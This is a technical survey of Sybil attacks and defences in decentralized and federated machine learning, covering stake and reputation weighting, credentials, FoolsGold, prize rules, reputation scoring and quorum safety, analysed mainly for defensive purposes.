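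Suppose a network gives an identity with score $s$ a weight of $s^c$, where the score might be stake, dataset size or reputation. An operator who divides its score equally among $K$ identities then has a total weight of

$$K\left(\frac{s}{K}\right)^c = K^{1-c}\,s^c$$

so splitting multiplies its weight by $K^{1-c}$. With square-root weighting ($c = 0.5$), 100 identities have ten times the weight of one. With linear weighting ($c = 1$), splitting makes no difference. With squared weighting ($c = 2$), 100 identities have a hundredth of the weight of one, so operators gain by pooling their scores under a single name. One vote per identity corresponds to $c = 0$, and the gain is $K$ itself.

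The table applies this to an attacker who holds 2,500 tokens, or 20 per cent of the total, in a network where 100 honest participants hold 100 tokens each.

| Weight of an identity | Attacker's share of the weight with 1 identity | With 25 identities | With 2,500 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 1.0% | 20% | 96.2% |
| Square root of stake | 4.8% | 20% | 71.4% |
| Stake | 20% | 20% | 20% |
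| Stake squared | 86.2% | 20% | 0.2% |

Square-root weighting limits a large stakeholder to 4.8 per cent of the weight only if it uses one identity. Under squared weighting, an attacker loses weight by splitting its stake, but it can control the network without any Sybils. A minimum deposit of 100 tokens would limit the attacker to 25 identities and, under the first three rules, to at most 20 per cent of the weight. It would also exclude anyone with fewer than 100 tokens.

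*FairWave* (Mujaddiq, 2026) lists the same gains for square-root and linear weighting, and a gain of about $K$ when weight grows with the logarithm of stake. For example, splitting 10,000 tokens ten ways gives a gain of 7.5 rather than 10. FairWave is a design for blockchain consensus that uses separate rules for selection and reward instead of a single compromise. Selection weight rises faster than stake, which discourages splitting, and the reward formula contains a square root, which favours small holders. In Mujaddiq's simulations, a validator does best with one identity.

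The formula assumes that an operator can divide its score freely among identities, as it can with tokens or data. Reputation can't be divided this way because each identity has to earn its own. However, many schemes cap reputation, and two identities at the cap have twice the weight of one, just as they would with one vote each.

### What an identity can cost

If voting weight depends on a scarce resource, nobody needs to know who is behind each name. Computation was the earliest candidate. Anyone with a machine can take part, but a puzzle hard enough to limit a data centre excludes phones and old laptops. An attacker can also rent computing power for the few minutes a test lasts, and the test wastes energy unless the work is useful. Gauntlet, an open system that pays peers to train a language model, gives each peer its own data to train on, so one piece of work cannot earn pay under several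 names.

Stake fits Douceur's condition of simultaneous testing better than computation does. A token deposited under one name cannot back another at the same time, and the ledger shows all deposits at once. However, stake excludes people with useful data or skills but no money, and it leaves the network open to anyone rich enough. Ownership is often concentrated even without an attack. Mujaddiq cites measurements on Ethereum, Cosmos Hub and Solana in which as few as three to seven staking pools together hold the one-third share that can break a Byzantine voting protocol. Stake also costs an attacker nothing if the network gives it away. Dong and colleagues' clients each start with 64 tokens, and a real system that gave every new account the same grant would give an attacker more stake for each Sybil created.

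Verified credentials bring back the trusted authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of 90 papers on the subject either recommended certification or offered no solution. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, apply certification to hospitals, which public authorities already license. Their design, TBFL, works as follows:

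1. A licensing board or health ministry checks a hospital's documents and signs a credential that ties the hospital's ledger address to an expiry date.
2. A smart contract checks the signature and adds the address to its list of authorised senders. The board can revoke the credential later.
3. In each round, the hospital trains the model, records a hash of its update through the contract, and sends the update itself to a central aggregator.
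4. The aggregator averages only those updates whose hashes the contract has accepted.

Tertulino and colleagues divided 546,028 real hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and tested how well a model could predict deaths in hospital. Scores are ranking probabilities, as in Dong and colleagues' X-ray test, so guessing would score 0.5. Without an attack, the model scored 0.874. When five Sybils sent the same random update and each claimed an average-sized dataset, the score under plain averaging fell to 0.568. The contract rejected all 15,785 updates that Sybils tried to register, and the score stayed at 0.873 even when 15 of the 25 participants were Sybils.

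This protection works whatever the Sybils send, but it does not cover hospitals that hold credentials. Tertulino and colleagues exclude poisoning by these hospitals from their threat model, although they did test it. When the largest hospital trained on reversed labels, the average score over three runs fell from 0.872 to 0.746, and with two such hospitals it fell to 0.411. When the aggregator used the median of the admitted updates instead of their mean, the score stayed at 0.893 or higher in both cases. The hospitals in these tests declared their true dataset sizes. A hospital that exaggerated its size would gain weight in the plain average, and the credential would not prevent this.

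Credentials exclude anyone the issuer does not recognise, such as an unlicensed research group, a clinic in another country or a volunteer with a spare computer. They also depend on the issuer being honest and careful, since one corrupt official could license ten fictitious hospitals. The ledger would record those approvals publicly but could not stop them. Tertulino and colleagues concede that ordinary certificates, checked by an operator whom all the hospitals trust, would exclude Sybils just as well and at almost no cost. Their ledger is useful when the hospitals want to check admissions for themselves. For ten hospitals, it would cost about $28 a round on the main Ethereum network and about $0.14 on a network built on top of it.

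A waiting period is the easiest condition to impose on new identities. A network can give them no vote for their first 100 rounds, or limit how many join in each round, as some of the systems reviewed in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) do. Waiting delays an attack, but one operator can wait with 1,000 identities as easily as with one. A limit on entry can also shut out honest newcomers. If 990 Sybils and ten honest clients apply and the network admits ten at random, on average 9.9 of those admitted will be Sybils. Reputation systems build on the idea of requiring useful work during the wait. This increases the effort needed for each identity, but a patient attacker can do the work too.

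A submission fee, such as the one Zanolini and Le propose against lucky wins, avoids the question of identity by charging for each attempt.

### FoolsGold and updates that look alike

An alternative is to let anyone join and look for identities that behave like one party. FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues introduced in the same paper, assumes that Sybils with a common goal send similar updates, while honest clients with different data do not. The server in their design works through these steps in every round:

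1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far. A single update contains a lot of randomness from training, and the sum shows the client's overall direction.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of sums and notes each client's closest match.
3. It reduces the similarity between an honest client and a Sybil if the Sybil has an even closer match elsewhere. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
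4. It gives client $i$ a provisional weight $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j cs_{ij}$, where $cs_{ij}$ is the similarity to client $j$, and divides all the weights by the largest.
5. It stretches the weights towards 0 and 1 with the formula below, and cuts off anything outside that range.

$$\alpha_i' = \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

With $\kappa = 1$, the value Fung and colleagues use, the last step changes any weight below about 0.38 to 0 and any above about 0.62 to 1. Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.2 to an honest client. Pardoning reduces the honest client's similarity to the Sybils to 0.04, so its provisional weight is 0.96 and each Sybil's is 0.05. The last step then gives the honest client a weight of 1 and the Sybils 0. Without that step, 990 Sybils with a weight of 0.05 each would outweigh ten honest clients by about five to one.

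Fung and colleagues ran that attack with 990 Sybils against ten honest clients, and FoolsGold stopped it. Multi-Krum failed once Sybils exceeded a third of the clients, even though it was given their exact number. *ProDiGy* (2025) observes that robust averaging rules such as Multi-Krum treat similar updates as a sign of honesty, while Sybil defences such as FoolsGold treat them as a sign of collusion.

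Honest clients can therefore be penalised for resembling each other. Suppose two clinics in the same town treat similar patients, and their summed updates have a similarity of 0.75, while every other pair in the network has 0.2. Each clinic gets a provisional weight of 0.25, or 0.31 after the division, and the last step reduces it to 0. Neither clinic influences the model, even though nobody is attacking. In one of Fung and colleagues' experiments, on records of network intrusions, FoolsGold penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with a lone attacker.

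Other tests in the same paper are more favourable to the defence. The attack succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time even when all ten honest clients drew their images from the same mix, because random variation in training kept their updates distinct. But this figure doesn't show whether the defence also discarded honest work.

FoolsGold detects Sybils by the similarity of their updates, so it cannot detect an attacker with a single identity. Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with Multi-Krum, set to remove one outlier, and the combination stopped a lone attacker and five Sybils at once. Sybils can also make their updates look different without changing the combined effect, if one adds random noise and another subtracts the same noise. Comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model defeated this trick. A more careful attacker can calculate how similar its Sybils look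 and send poison only when the similarity is below a threshold. Fung and colleagues estimate that at a very strict threshold this attacker needs at least ten Sybils for each honest client who opposes it. FoolsGold therefore makes such an attack harder, but only slightly where identities are free.

Tertulino and colleagues used a simpler disguise, in which each Sybil added its own noise to a shared random update. This lowered the similarity between Sybils to about 0.5. The updates from honest hospitals, whose patients share the same medical patterns, were then more alike than those from the Sybils. With five Sybils among 15 participants, FoolsGold had given the Sybils all of the weight by the 26th round, and the model's score fell to 0.464. The study's version of FoolsGold left out the comparison of important parameters, but noise spread over every parameter would probably disguise the Sybils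 even with that step.

The table gives their results for Sybils that trained on real records with reversed labels, alongside ten honest hospitals.

| Defence | 5 Sybils | 10 Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Credentials with plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

FoolsGold did well here because Sybils with the same reversed goal send similar updates. The median and Krum worked only while Sybils were a minority. An attacker who knows which defence a network uses can choose the behaviour that defeats it, but the credential check does not depend on behaviour.

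FoolsGold is also poorly suited to training without a central server, because it needs every client's history in one place and compares every pair of clients, which means 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 clients. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises this overhead and proposes SybilWall, which adapts the idea to networks without a server.

### Rank prizes and pay per step

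Even if Sybils cannot damage the model, they can still take money from honest participants. The QSB contest on defending Bitcoin offered $20,000. Part of it went to the top three solvers in each of two periods, and everyone who had improved the best score by at least 3 per cent shared a further $6,000. Zanolini and Le applied these rules to the public record of one of the contest's two tracks, which lists 44 accepted steps by 27 solvers. The leading solver of the second period would have won $6,000, but could have won $9,600 by submitting the same steps under two names and taking both first and second prize. They don't suggest that anyone did this, and the same solver came second in the official ranking, which combined both tracks.

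Their alternative pays each accepted step for the progress it adds. The sponsor fixes a price curve $\Phi$ in advance, and a step that raises the best score from $a$ to $b$ earns

$$\Phi(b) - \Phi(a)$$

Suppose Carol raises a score from 0 to 4, and then Alice raises it to 14 in two steps of 5. If the prizes for the largest total gains are $600 and $400, Alice gets $600 and Carol gets $400. But if Alice uses a different name for each step, each name has a gain of 5, so she gets the whole $1,000 and Carol gets nothing. At a fixed price of $100 a point, Alice earns $1,000 whether she uses one name or two, and Carol earns $400.

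Cutting a step into smaller ones does not help either, because the intermediate scores cancel. If a solver stops at $m$ on the way from $a$ to $b$, the two payments are $\Phi(m) - \Phi(a)$ and $\Phi(b) - \Phi(m)$, which add up to $\Phi(b) - \Phi(a)$. Zanolini and Le also prove the converse, that if a step's pay depends only on its starting and finishing scores, and no solver can gain by cutting or merging steps, the rule must have this form. A rule that pays the square of the gain, for example, pays 100 for one step of 10 points but only 10 for ten steps of 1 point, which matches the splitting formula with $c = 2$.

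The next table shows the most a solver or pair of solvers could gain from each trick in the replay. The copier in the last column takes the final best solution and improves it by the smallest recorded step.

| Rule for the same $20,000 | Using extra names | Two solvers pooling | Cutting a step in two | Paid to a copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSB's prizes and shared pool | $4,167 | $3,286 | $0 | $0 |
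| Winner takes all | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Fixed bonus per step | $0 | $0 | $488 | $488 |
| Pay for progress | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2.48 |

The proof requires exact scores. If scores are noisy, each extra identity gives an attacker another chance of being paid by luck, which is why the submission fee is necessary. The sponsor must also choose a price curve, which affects how the money is divided. Applied to the history of a public contest to train a small language model faster, a fixed price per second saved would give 85 per cent of the money to the first ten of 91 improvements, while a price based on relative improvement would give them 43 per cent.

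Paying for progress also fails to reward work that helps others improve later. A sponsor could ask solvers to name the earlier steps they built on and reward those steps, but free identities make this easy to exploit. Suppose naming Alice's step raises her pay. If Bob, who really used it, loses nothing by naming it, he and Alice gain together. A cheat who owned both accounts would make the same gain by naming a step they had not used, and the network could not tell the two cases apart. Zanolini and Le prove that a rule which neither punishes honest credit nor rewards false credit can pay no more for credit than lying costs, which is zero if lying is free.

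Paying for progress suits contests such as Teutonic, which adopt one improvement at a time. In a federated round that averages 20 updates, only the average's gain is measured, and the network has to divide the reward among the clients. Dividing it equally would give half to an operator with ten of the 20 identities.

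## How is reputation earned and turned into votes?

Stake, credentials and fees are barriers to joining the network. Reputation adds a barrier after joining, because an identity gains voting power only by doing work that the network rates as good. How much protection this gives depends on how the network turns an identity's record into a score, and on how much more a proven participant's vote counts than a newcomer's.

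### Scoring a record

The most common method is the Beta model, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002 for rating sellers. It counts a participant's good outcomes $G$ and bad outcomes $B$ and gives a score of

$$\frac{G+1}{G+B+2}$$

Someone with no record scores 0.5. Nine good outcomes out of ten give 0.83, and 90 out of 100 give 0.89. Adding 1 to the good outcomes and 2 to the total keeps a short record from producing an extreme score. *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* (2021) explains that this score is the mean of a beta distribution that starts out flat. If every success rate was equally likely at the start, the score is the probability that the next outcome will be good.

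This formula gives an outcome from last year the same influence as one from today, so most systems let old outcomes fade. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, Jia and colleagues multiply both counts by 0.95 after each round and then add the latest outcome:

$$\alpha \leftarrow 0.95\,\alpha + o, \qquad \beta \leftarrow 0.95\,\beta + (1-o), \qquad r = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Here $o$ is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and both counts start at 1. A newcomer's first good outcome gives $\alpha = 1.95$ and $\beta = 0.95$, so its score rises to 0.67. An outcome's influence halves in about 14 rounds.

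*On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021) uses separate fading factors for good and bad behaviour, so that good behaviour fades faster. Cairn, the scoring system in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), fades scores towards their starting value as time passes. A participant with 18 good ratings and no bad ones scores 0.95, which falls to 0.68 after four half-lives without new ratings. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, a node that leaves and returns within 100 cycles keeps its old score.

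The second method is a moving average, which PoCQ, the hospital design from Abed and colleagues, uses:

$$R \leftarrow 0.9R + 0.1\rho$$

The outcome $\rho$ is +1 if the network accepts the node's update and −1 if it rejects it, and PoCQ keeps the score between 0 and 1. For a node at 0.5, an acceptance adds 0.05 and a rejection subtracts 0.15. Scores stay fixed for the first five rounds. After that, three rejections in a row take a node from 0.5 to below 0.1, where PoCQ suspends it. A node with a perfect score is suspended after six. In the long run the score settles near $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of the node's updates that pass. An honest hospital with unusual data, whose updates pass 55 per cent of the time, would therefore end up with a score near the suspension limit of 0.1.

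Subjective logic splits the score into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1:

$$\text{belief} = \frac{G}{G+B+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{B}{G+B+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{G+B+2}$$

The Beta score equals belief plus half the uncertainty. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) identifies explicit uncertainty as what subjective logic adds to the Beta model. A newcomer, a node with three good and three bad outcomes, and a node with 30 of each all have a Beta score of 0.5, but their uncertainties are 1, 0.25 and 0.03.

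The table applies each method to the same four outcomes.

| Method | Start | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, no fading | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Beta, fading by 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.672 | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.669 |
| PoCQ's moving average | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.595 | 0.436 | 0.492 |
| Belief | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Disbelief | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
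| Uncertainty | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Jia and colleagues prefer the fading Beta model to a moving average partly because it provides an uncertainty estimate, $1/(\alpha+\beta)$. The scores themselves soon behave alike, because $\alpha+\beta$ climbs towards 20, at which point each update amounts to the moving average $r \leftarrow 0.95r + 0.05o$. In the early rounds, the Beta model has little evidence, so each outcome moves the score further. Its slow fading protects established nodes. A node with a perfect record in OpenCLAW-Nexus would have to submit 24 bad updates in a row before its score fell below 0.3, the level at which it loses its vote.

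### From scores to votes

A reputation-weighted vote adds up the reputation of the voters who approve and compares it with the reputation of everyone entitled to vote. The proposal passes if

$$\sum_{\text{approving}} r_i \;\ge\; q \sum_{\text{eligible}} r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reputation of voter $i$ and $q$ is the quorum. Suppose five voters have reputations of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the first three approve. They hold 2.6 of 3.6, or 72 per cent, which passes a 67 per cent quorum. With equal votes they would have 60 per cent and fail. An eligible voter who stays silent has the same effect as one who votes against.

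PoCQ needs only a simple majority of the assigned validators' reputation. OpenCLAW-Nexus counts all eligible nodes and sets a higher quorum for more important decisions: 67 per cent for the result of a training round, 75 for a saved checkpoint, 80 for a change to the model's architecture and 90 for a change to the protocol.

Some designs convert the reputation score before using it to weight votes. *Security and Verifiability in Federated Learning* (Ghanta, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts clients into three tiers. A client's vote counts 10 if its reputation is more than half a standard deviation above the average, 1 if it is more than half a standard deviation below, and 5 otherwise. If five clients have reputations of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, their votes count 1, 1, 5, 10 and 10. The top two hold 74 per cent of the weight, although all five reputations are almost the same. Each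 wrong vote reduces a client's voting power by 10 per cent, so a top-tier client can cast six wrong votes and still outweigh a middle-tier one.

In their system, each client earns reputation through its accuracy on its own validation data. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that it did the calculation correctly without seeing the data or the model. A proof took six minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. The proof doesn't cover the choice of images, so a client could raise its reputation by testing on easy ones.

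In the system that Umar, Abadi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Decentralized Weather Forecasting via Distributed Machine Learning and Blockchain-Based Model Validation*, clients score each submitted model and a smart contract averages the scores, weighted by reputation. New clients start with no reputation and need ten points before they can score models. The contract computes the result as soon as the scorers' combined reputation passes a threshold, and ignores later scores. If the threshold were 100 points, three colluders with 40 points each could decide the result by submitting first, even if honest clients with 500 points were about to disagree. Umar and colleagues argue that voters who pay to have their scores processed earlier still have influence only in proportion to their reputation, but that is true only if later scores also count.

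### Why two conflicting models cannot both pass

If different parts of the network adopt different models, their work is no longer compatible. A 67 per cent quorum prevents this as long as attackers hold less than 33 per cent of a fixed total weight.

1. The voters for A hold at least 67, and so do the voters for B. Together that is at least 134.
2. Only 100 exists, so voters who backed both models must hold at least 34.
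3. An honest voter backs at most one of two conflicting models, so the 34 belongs to attackers.
4. The attackers hold less than 33, so A and B cannot both have passed.

This is the PBFT argument with weights in place of head counts. *Proof of Useful Attestation* (Stefanović, 2026) proves the same result for a blockchain where each validator's voting power is its stake multiplied by its reputation. In general, two conflicting proposals can both reach a quorum $q$ only if attackers hold at least $2q-1$ of the weight. Attackers who hold more than $1-q$ of the weight can stop every proposal by refusing to vote.

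| Quorum | Weight attackers need to pass two conflicting models | Weight above which attackers can block everything |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 34% | 33% |
| 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% |

Jia and colleagues state their theorem for attackers who hold less than $1-q$ of the weight, a stricter limit than the proof needs at higher quorums. A higher quorum makes a split less likely but gives small groups a veto. With a 90 per cent quorum, 11 per cent of the weight can block any change to the protocol.

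The proof also does not guarantee that the winning model is good. If attackers hold 32 of 100 units of voting weight and back a poisoned model, they need another 35 of the 68 units held by honest voters. The model passes if voters with slightly more than half of the honest weight fail to notice the poison.

### When the weights change

The proof assumes a fixed total, but reputation changes after every round. Suppose two honest groups, X and Y, hold 50 and 30 per cent of the weight, and attackers hold 20. After the scores change, X holds 30 and Y holds 50. X votes for model A, Y votes for model B, and the attackers vote for both. Nodes still using the old weights count 70 per cent for A, while nodes using the new weights count 70 per cent for B. Both models pass, although the attackers never held more than 20 per cent and no honest voter voted twice.

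OpenCLAW-Nexus avoids this by taking a snapshot of the weights when someone makes a proposal and using it until the vote ends. Stefanović's design changes reputations only at the end of each epoch, which lasts about four hours. Both solutions require every voter to have the same snapshot. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, each node keeps its own scores for its peers, so the nodes must agree on one set of scores before they can vote on a model.

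Agreeing on the voting weights is as hard as agreeing on the model. Heydari, Silvestre and Bessani (2023), in *How Hard is Asynchronous Weight Reassignment?*, study storage systems in which a majority of the weight decides, assuming that some servers may crash and that messages can take any length of time. They prove that any method for changing the weights safely could also solve consensus, the problem of getting all working machines to settle on one value. No method can guarantee consensus under those conditions.

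The proof uses four servers, one of which may crash. The first has a weight of 1.5 and the others have 0.83 each, for a total of 4. No server may hold half the total, because its crash would then stop the system. The first server requests an extra 0.5, while each of the others requests to give up 0.5. Any one of these requests is safe, but any two together would leave the first server with exactly half, so a correct method has to grant one and refuse the rest. If each server writes down a proposed value beforehand, they can all reach consensus by adopting the value from the server whose request was granted.

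A network with a working ledger can escape this result, because the ledger already provides consensus, usually on the assumption that messages eventually arrive within some time limit. It can record each change of weights in a block before anyone uses it. Nodes that only pass scores to each other have no such protection. But recording the weights does not stop attackers from gaining weight between votes. Each vote can be safe while the attackers' share rises from 20 to 40 per cent over many rounds. Jia and colleagues expect the fading of old outcomes to limit this but do not prove it. They also do not claim that the network will keep reaching decisions while weights and membership change.

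### How much a better record should count

PoCQ and OpenCLAW-Nexus use the score itself as the voting weight. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights in 1982, and Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate their result. Suppose that voters make mistakes independently, that voter $i$ is right with a known probability $p_i$, and that a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad. The rule with the fewest errors gives each voter the weight

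$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

which is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right.

For example, a voter who is right 95 per cent of the time approves a model, and three who are right 70 per cent of the time reject it. The probability that the first voter is right and the other three are wrong is $0.95 \times 0.3^3 = 0.026$, and the probability of the reverse is $0.05 \times 0.7^3 = 0.017$. The first case is more likely, so the network should accept the model. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves the general result by pairing each pattern of votes with its opposite in this way. The log-odds weights give the same answer, with 2.94 for the first voter and 2.54 for the other three combined. If votes were weighted by accuracy instead, the three would win by 2.10 to 0.95.

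| Probability that the voter is right | Score as weight | Score minus one half | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 1.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.94 |

Weighting votes by reputation score may change very little. Suppose a voter's score is their probability of being right, and a committee has one voter who scores 0.95 and four who score 0.60. A simple majority is right 80.4 per cent of the time. Weighting votes by the scores produces the same decisions, because the best voter still needs two others to win. Log-odds weights let the best voter decide alone, so the committee is right 95 per cent of the time.

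Log-odds also give no weight to a voter with a score of 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss. New identities that start at 0.5 would therefore have no influence, however many there were. A voter below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so its approval counts as a reason to reject. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that such weights are mathematically optimal but can be problematic in practice. An attacker could earn a low score on purpose and then approve good models to get them rejected. Setting negative weights to zero prevents this.

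The formula also requires each voter's true accuracy, which nobody knows exactly. A voter who has been right five times out of five has an observed accuracy of 1, which would give it an infinite log-odds weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the observed accuracy minus one half, which approximates the log-odds near 0.5. This gives newcomers no weight and, in the committee above, also lets the best voter decide. With the Beta counts instead, the best weight is $\ln(\alpha/\beta)$ if all accuracies were equally likely at the start. This gives 1.79 after five correct votes out of five and 2.77 after 95 out of 100.

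Reputation must also reflect how reliably a node votes. PoCQ and OpenCLAW-Nexus calculate it from the quality of a node's own updates, then use it to weight the node's votes on other nodes' updates. A hospital with excellent data may judge other updates carelessly, and an attacker can submit good updates while voting dishonestly.

Colluding voters break the assumption of independence. If three attackers have each earned a score of 0.95, their combined log-odds weight is 8.83, and it takes six honest voters at 0.85 to outvote them. If the scores themselves are used as weights, four honest voters are enough. Log-odds weights therefore protect better than raw scores against new identities, but worse against attackers who have already earned good records.

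### OpenCLAW-Nexus in practice

Jia and colleagues use one reputation score for three jobs: choosing who trains, weighting the updates and weighting the votes. A round works as follows:

1. The node that starts the round ranks the others by hardware (40 per cent of the ranking), reputation (30), spare capacity (20) and network speed (10), and picks the trainers.
2. Each trainer makes five passes over its data. It adds random noise during training, which limits what the update reveals about any single image.
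3. The network averages the updates, weighting each by its number of examples multiplied by its sender's reputation.
4. Nodes with a reputation above 0.3 vote on the new model, led by one of the ten nodes with the highest reputation.
5. If the model passes, the evaluators' majority on the public benchmark decides whether each sender's outcome was good or bad.

As written, the published algorithm changes reputations only after a successful vote. An attacker whose update is bad enough to make the whole round fail would therefore lose no reputation.

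The test network had 1,000 machines in nine regions, rented from three cloud providers. Of these, 200 had graphics processors and trained an image classifier, 100 at a time. The other 800 voted and relayed messages. Jia and colleagues describe reputation as a record of training updates but do not explain how machines that never train would earn it.

| Test | OpenCLAW-Nexus | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
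| Accuracy when 20% of trainers reverse their updates | 72.6% | FLTrust 73.1%, BALANCE 71.4% |
| Accuracy when 20% of trainers use LIE | 67.3% | Krum 58.4% |
| Successful rounds when 20% of trainers are unreliable | 91.9% | 83.1% choosing by hardware, 71.8% choosing at random |
| Correct votes on new models with 300 Sybils | 84.2% | 62.8% with a puzzle for each identity, 47.6% with votes by stake |

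Most of these figures come from a single run, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the 1.2-point lead over BALANCE, another serverless method, may not be meaningful. They also tested a backdoor attack but reported only the model's accuracy on clean images, which a backdoor is designed to preserve.

The weighted average reduces attackers' influence but doesn't remove it, because evaluators sometimes make mistakes. It took about 50 rounds for honest nodes' scores to rise above 0.85 and unreliable nodes' scores to fall below 0.40, and until then the system did about as well as plain averaging. With 20 per cent of trainers at 0.40 and the rest at 0.85, the attackers' share of the average falls from 20 per cent to 10.5 per cent. Jia and colleagues calculate that the evaluators' majority is wrong at most 17 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attacker whose every update was bad would still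 settle at a score of 0.17, and an honest node at 0.83.

### What 300 Sybils can do

The last row of the table is the paper's main evidence that reputation protects votes from Sybils. In that test, the attacker could create identities freely, each starting with a reputation of 0.5, and a vote counted as correct if it matched the true result on the public benchmark.

If 1,000 honest nodes each have a reputation of 0.85, their combined weight is 850. Attackers need a weight of 425 to hold a third of the total, which takes 850 Sybils with a reputation of 0.5 each. With equal votes, they would need 500. The weighting therefore multiplies the number of Sybils needed by only 1.7, the ratio of 0.85 to 0.5.

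Stefanović derives the same ratio, honest reputation divided by newcomer reputation, for the extra cost of an attack on his blockchain. He recommends a top score four to ten times the lowest, which makes an attack at most that many times as expensive. For the first 14 epochs reputation does not affect votes, so the ratio is 1. His ratio multiplies the cost of buying stake. In a network where identities are free, an attack would still cost almost nothing at a ratio of 1.7 or even 10. OpenCLAW-Nexus can never exceed a ratio of 2 because newcomers start at half of the maximum score. Sporas, an early reputation system described in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, starts newcomers at the minimum.

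A group of 300 Sybils is too small to hold a third of the weight under either rule, yet the alternatives made many wrong decisions. This may be because Sybils need a much smaller share of the weight to block good models than to pass bad ones. For example, if every Sybil opposes a good model and 15 per cent of the honest voters reject it by mistake, equal voting gives the model 850 of 1,300 votes, or 65 per cent, and it fails the 67 per cent quorum. With reputation weights, it gets 722.5 of 1,000, or 72 per cent, and passes. Sybils that abstain have the same effect as those that vote against the model, since their weight still counts towards the total.

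The paper is inconsistent about the size of the network, which matters here. Its text describes 300 Sybils as 30 per cent of the network, which implies 700 honest nodes, but the chart caption gives 1,000 honest nodes. The table shows the calculations for both.

| | 1,000 honest, equal votes | 1,000 honest, reputation | 700 honest, equal votes | 700 honest, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weight held by 300 Sybils | 23% | 15% | 30% | 20% |
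| Approval for a good model | 65% | 72% | 60% | 68% |
| Sybils needed to block it | 269 | 457 | 189 | 320 |
| Sybils needed for a third of the weight | 500 | 850 | 350 | 595 |

With 700 honest nodes, the good model passes under reputation weighting by less than one percentage point, and 20 more Sybils would block it. The calculation treats all proposals alike, but in a real network some are harder to judge than others, and voters who share a benchmark tend to make the same mistakes. It cannot reproduce the 84.2 per cent, but it shows why weighting could matter with 300 Sybils and stop mattering with slightly more.

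The alternatives were also weak baselines. The puzzle took five seconds of processor time per identity, so one processor core could admit all 300 Sybils in 25 minutes. The result for stake-weighted voting depends on how much stake the Sybils had, which Jia and colleagues do not report.

OpenCLAW-Nexus also makes new identities wait 100 cycles before they can coordinate the averaging or take part in "high-quorum votes". If this rule covered every vote and removed Sybils from the total, approval in the example would return to 85 per cent however many Sybils there were, and the weights would make no difference. Jia and colleagues do not say whether the rule covers the 67 per cent vote on each round, and they did not test the wait and the weights separately.

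The second defence is the uncertainty estimate. A node whose estimate is above 0.1 cannot take part in sensitive operations, whatever its score. An idle Sybil's estimate stays at 0.5, so it cannot qualify just by waiting. By the formula, the estimate falls below 0.1 after 12 judged updates. An identity whose 12 updates were all good would then have a score of 0.95, and its vote would count for more than that of an honest node at 0.85.

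## How do reputation schemes fail?

Reputation schemes weight each identity's vote by its past updates, on the assumption that its future updates will be of similar quality. An attacker can exploit this by submitting good updates before attacking, or by abandoning a bad record for a new identity. Colluding participants can also falsify the record itself. Some schemes misjudge honest clients even when nobody is attacking.

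### Behaving well, then attacking

In reputation farming, an attacker trains honestly until its score is high and then sends poisoned updates. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that carelessly designed reputation-based defences can create this weakness.

Reputation scores react slowly when a trusted node starts sending bad updates. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, a perfect score falls below 0.5 only after 14 bad updates in a row, and the node keeps its vote for ten more updates. PoCQ suspends such a node after six bad updates. A backdoor may need only one update, so an attacker could finish before either system responded.

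An attacker can also mix good and bad updates indefinitely. The table shows where the two scores settle if the network judges every update correctly and the attacker starts with a perfect score.

| Share of bad updates | Score in OpenCLAW-Nexus | Score in PoCQ |
|---|---|---|
| One in four | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| One in three | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| One in two | 0.49 to 0.51 | Suspended after 19 rounds |
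| Two in three | 0.32 to 0.35 | Suspended after 11 rounds |

The OpenCLAW-Nexus score stays close to the share of updates that the network judges good, so an attacker could poison two rounds in three and keep its vote. PoCQ is stricter, but an attacker who poisons every third round is never suspended.

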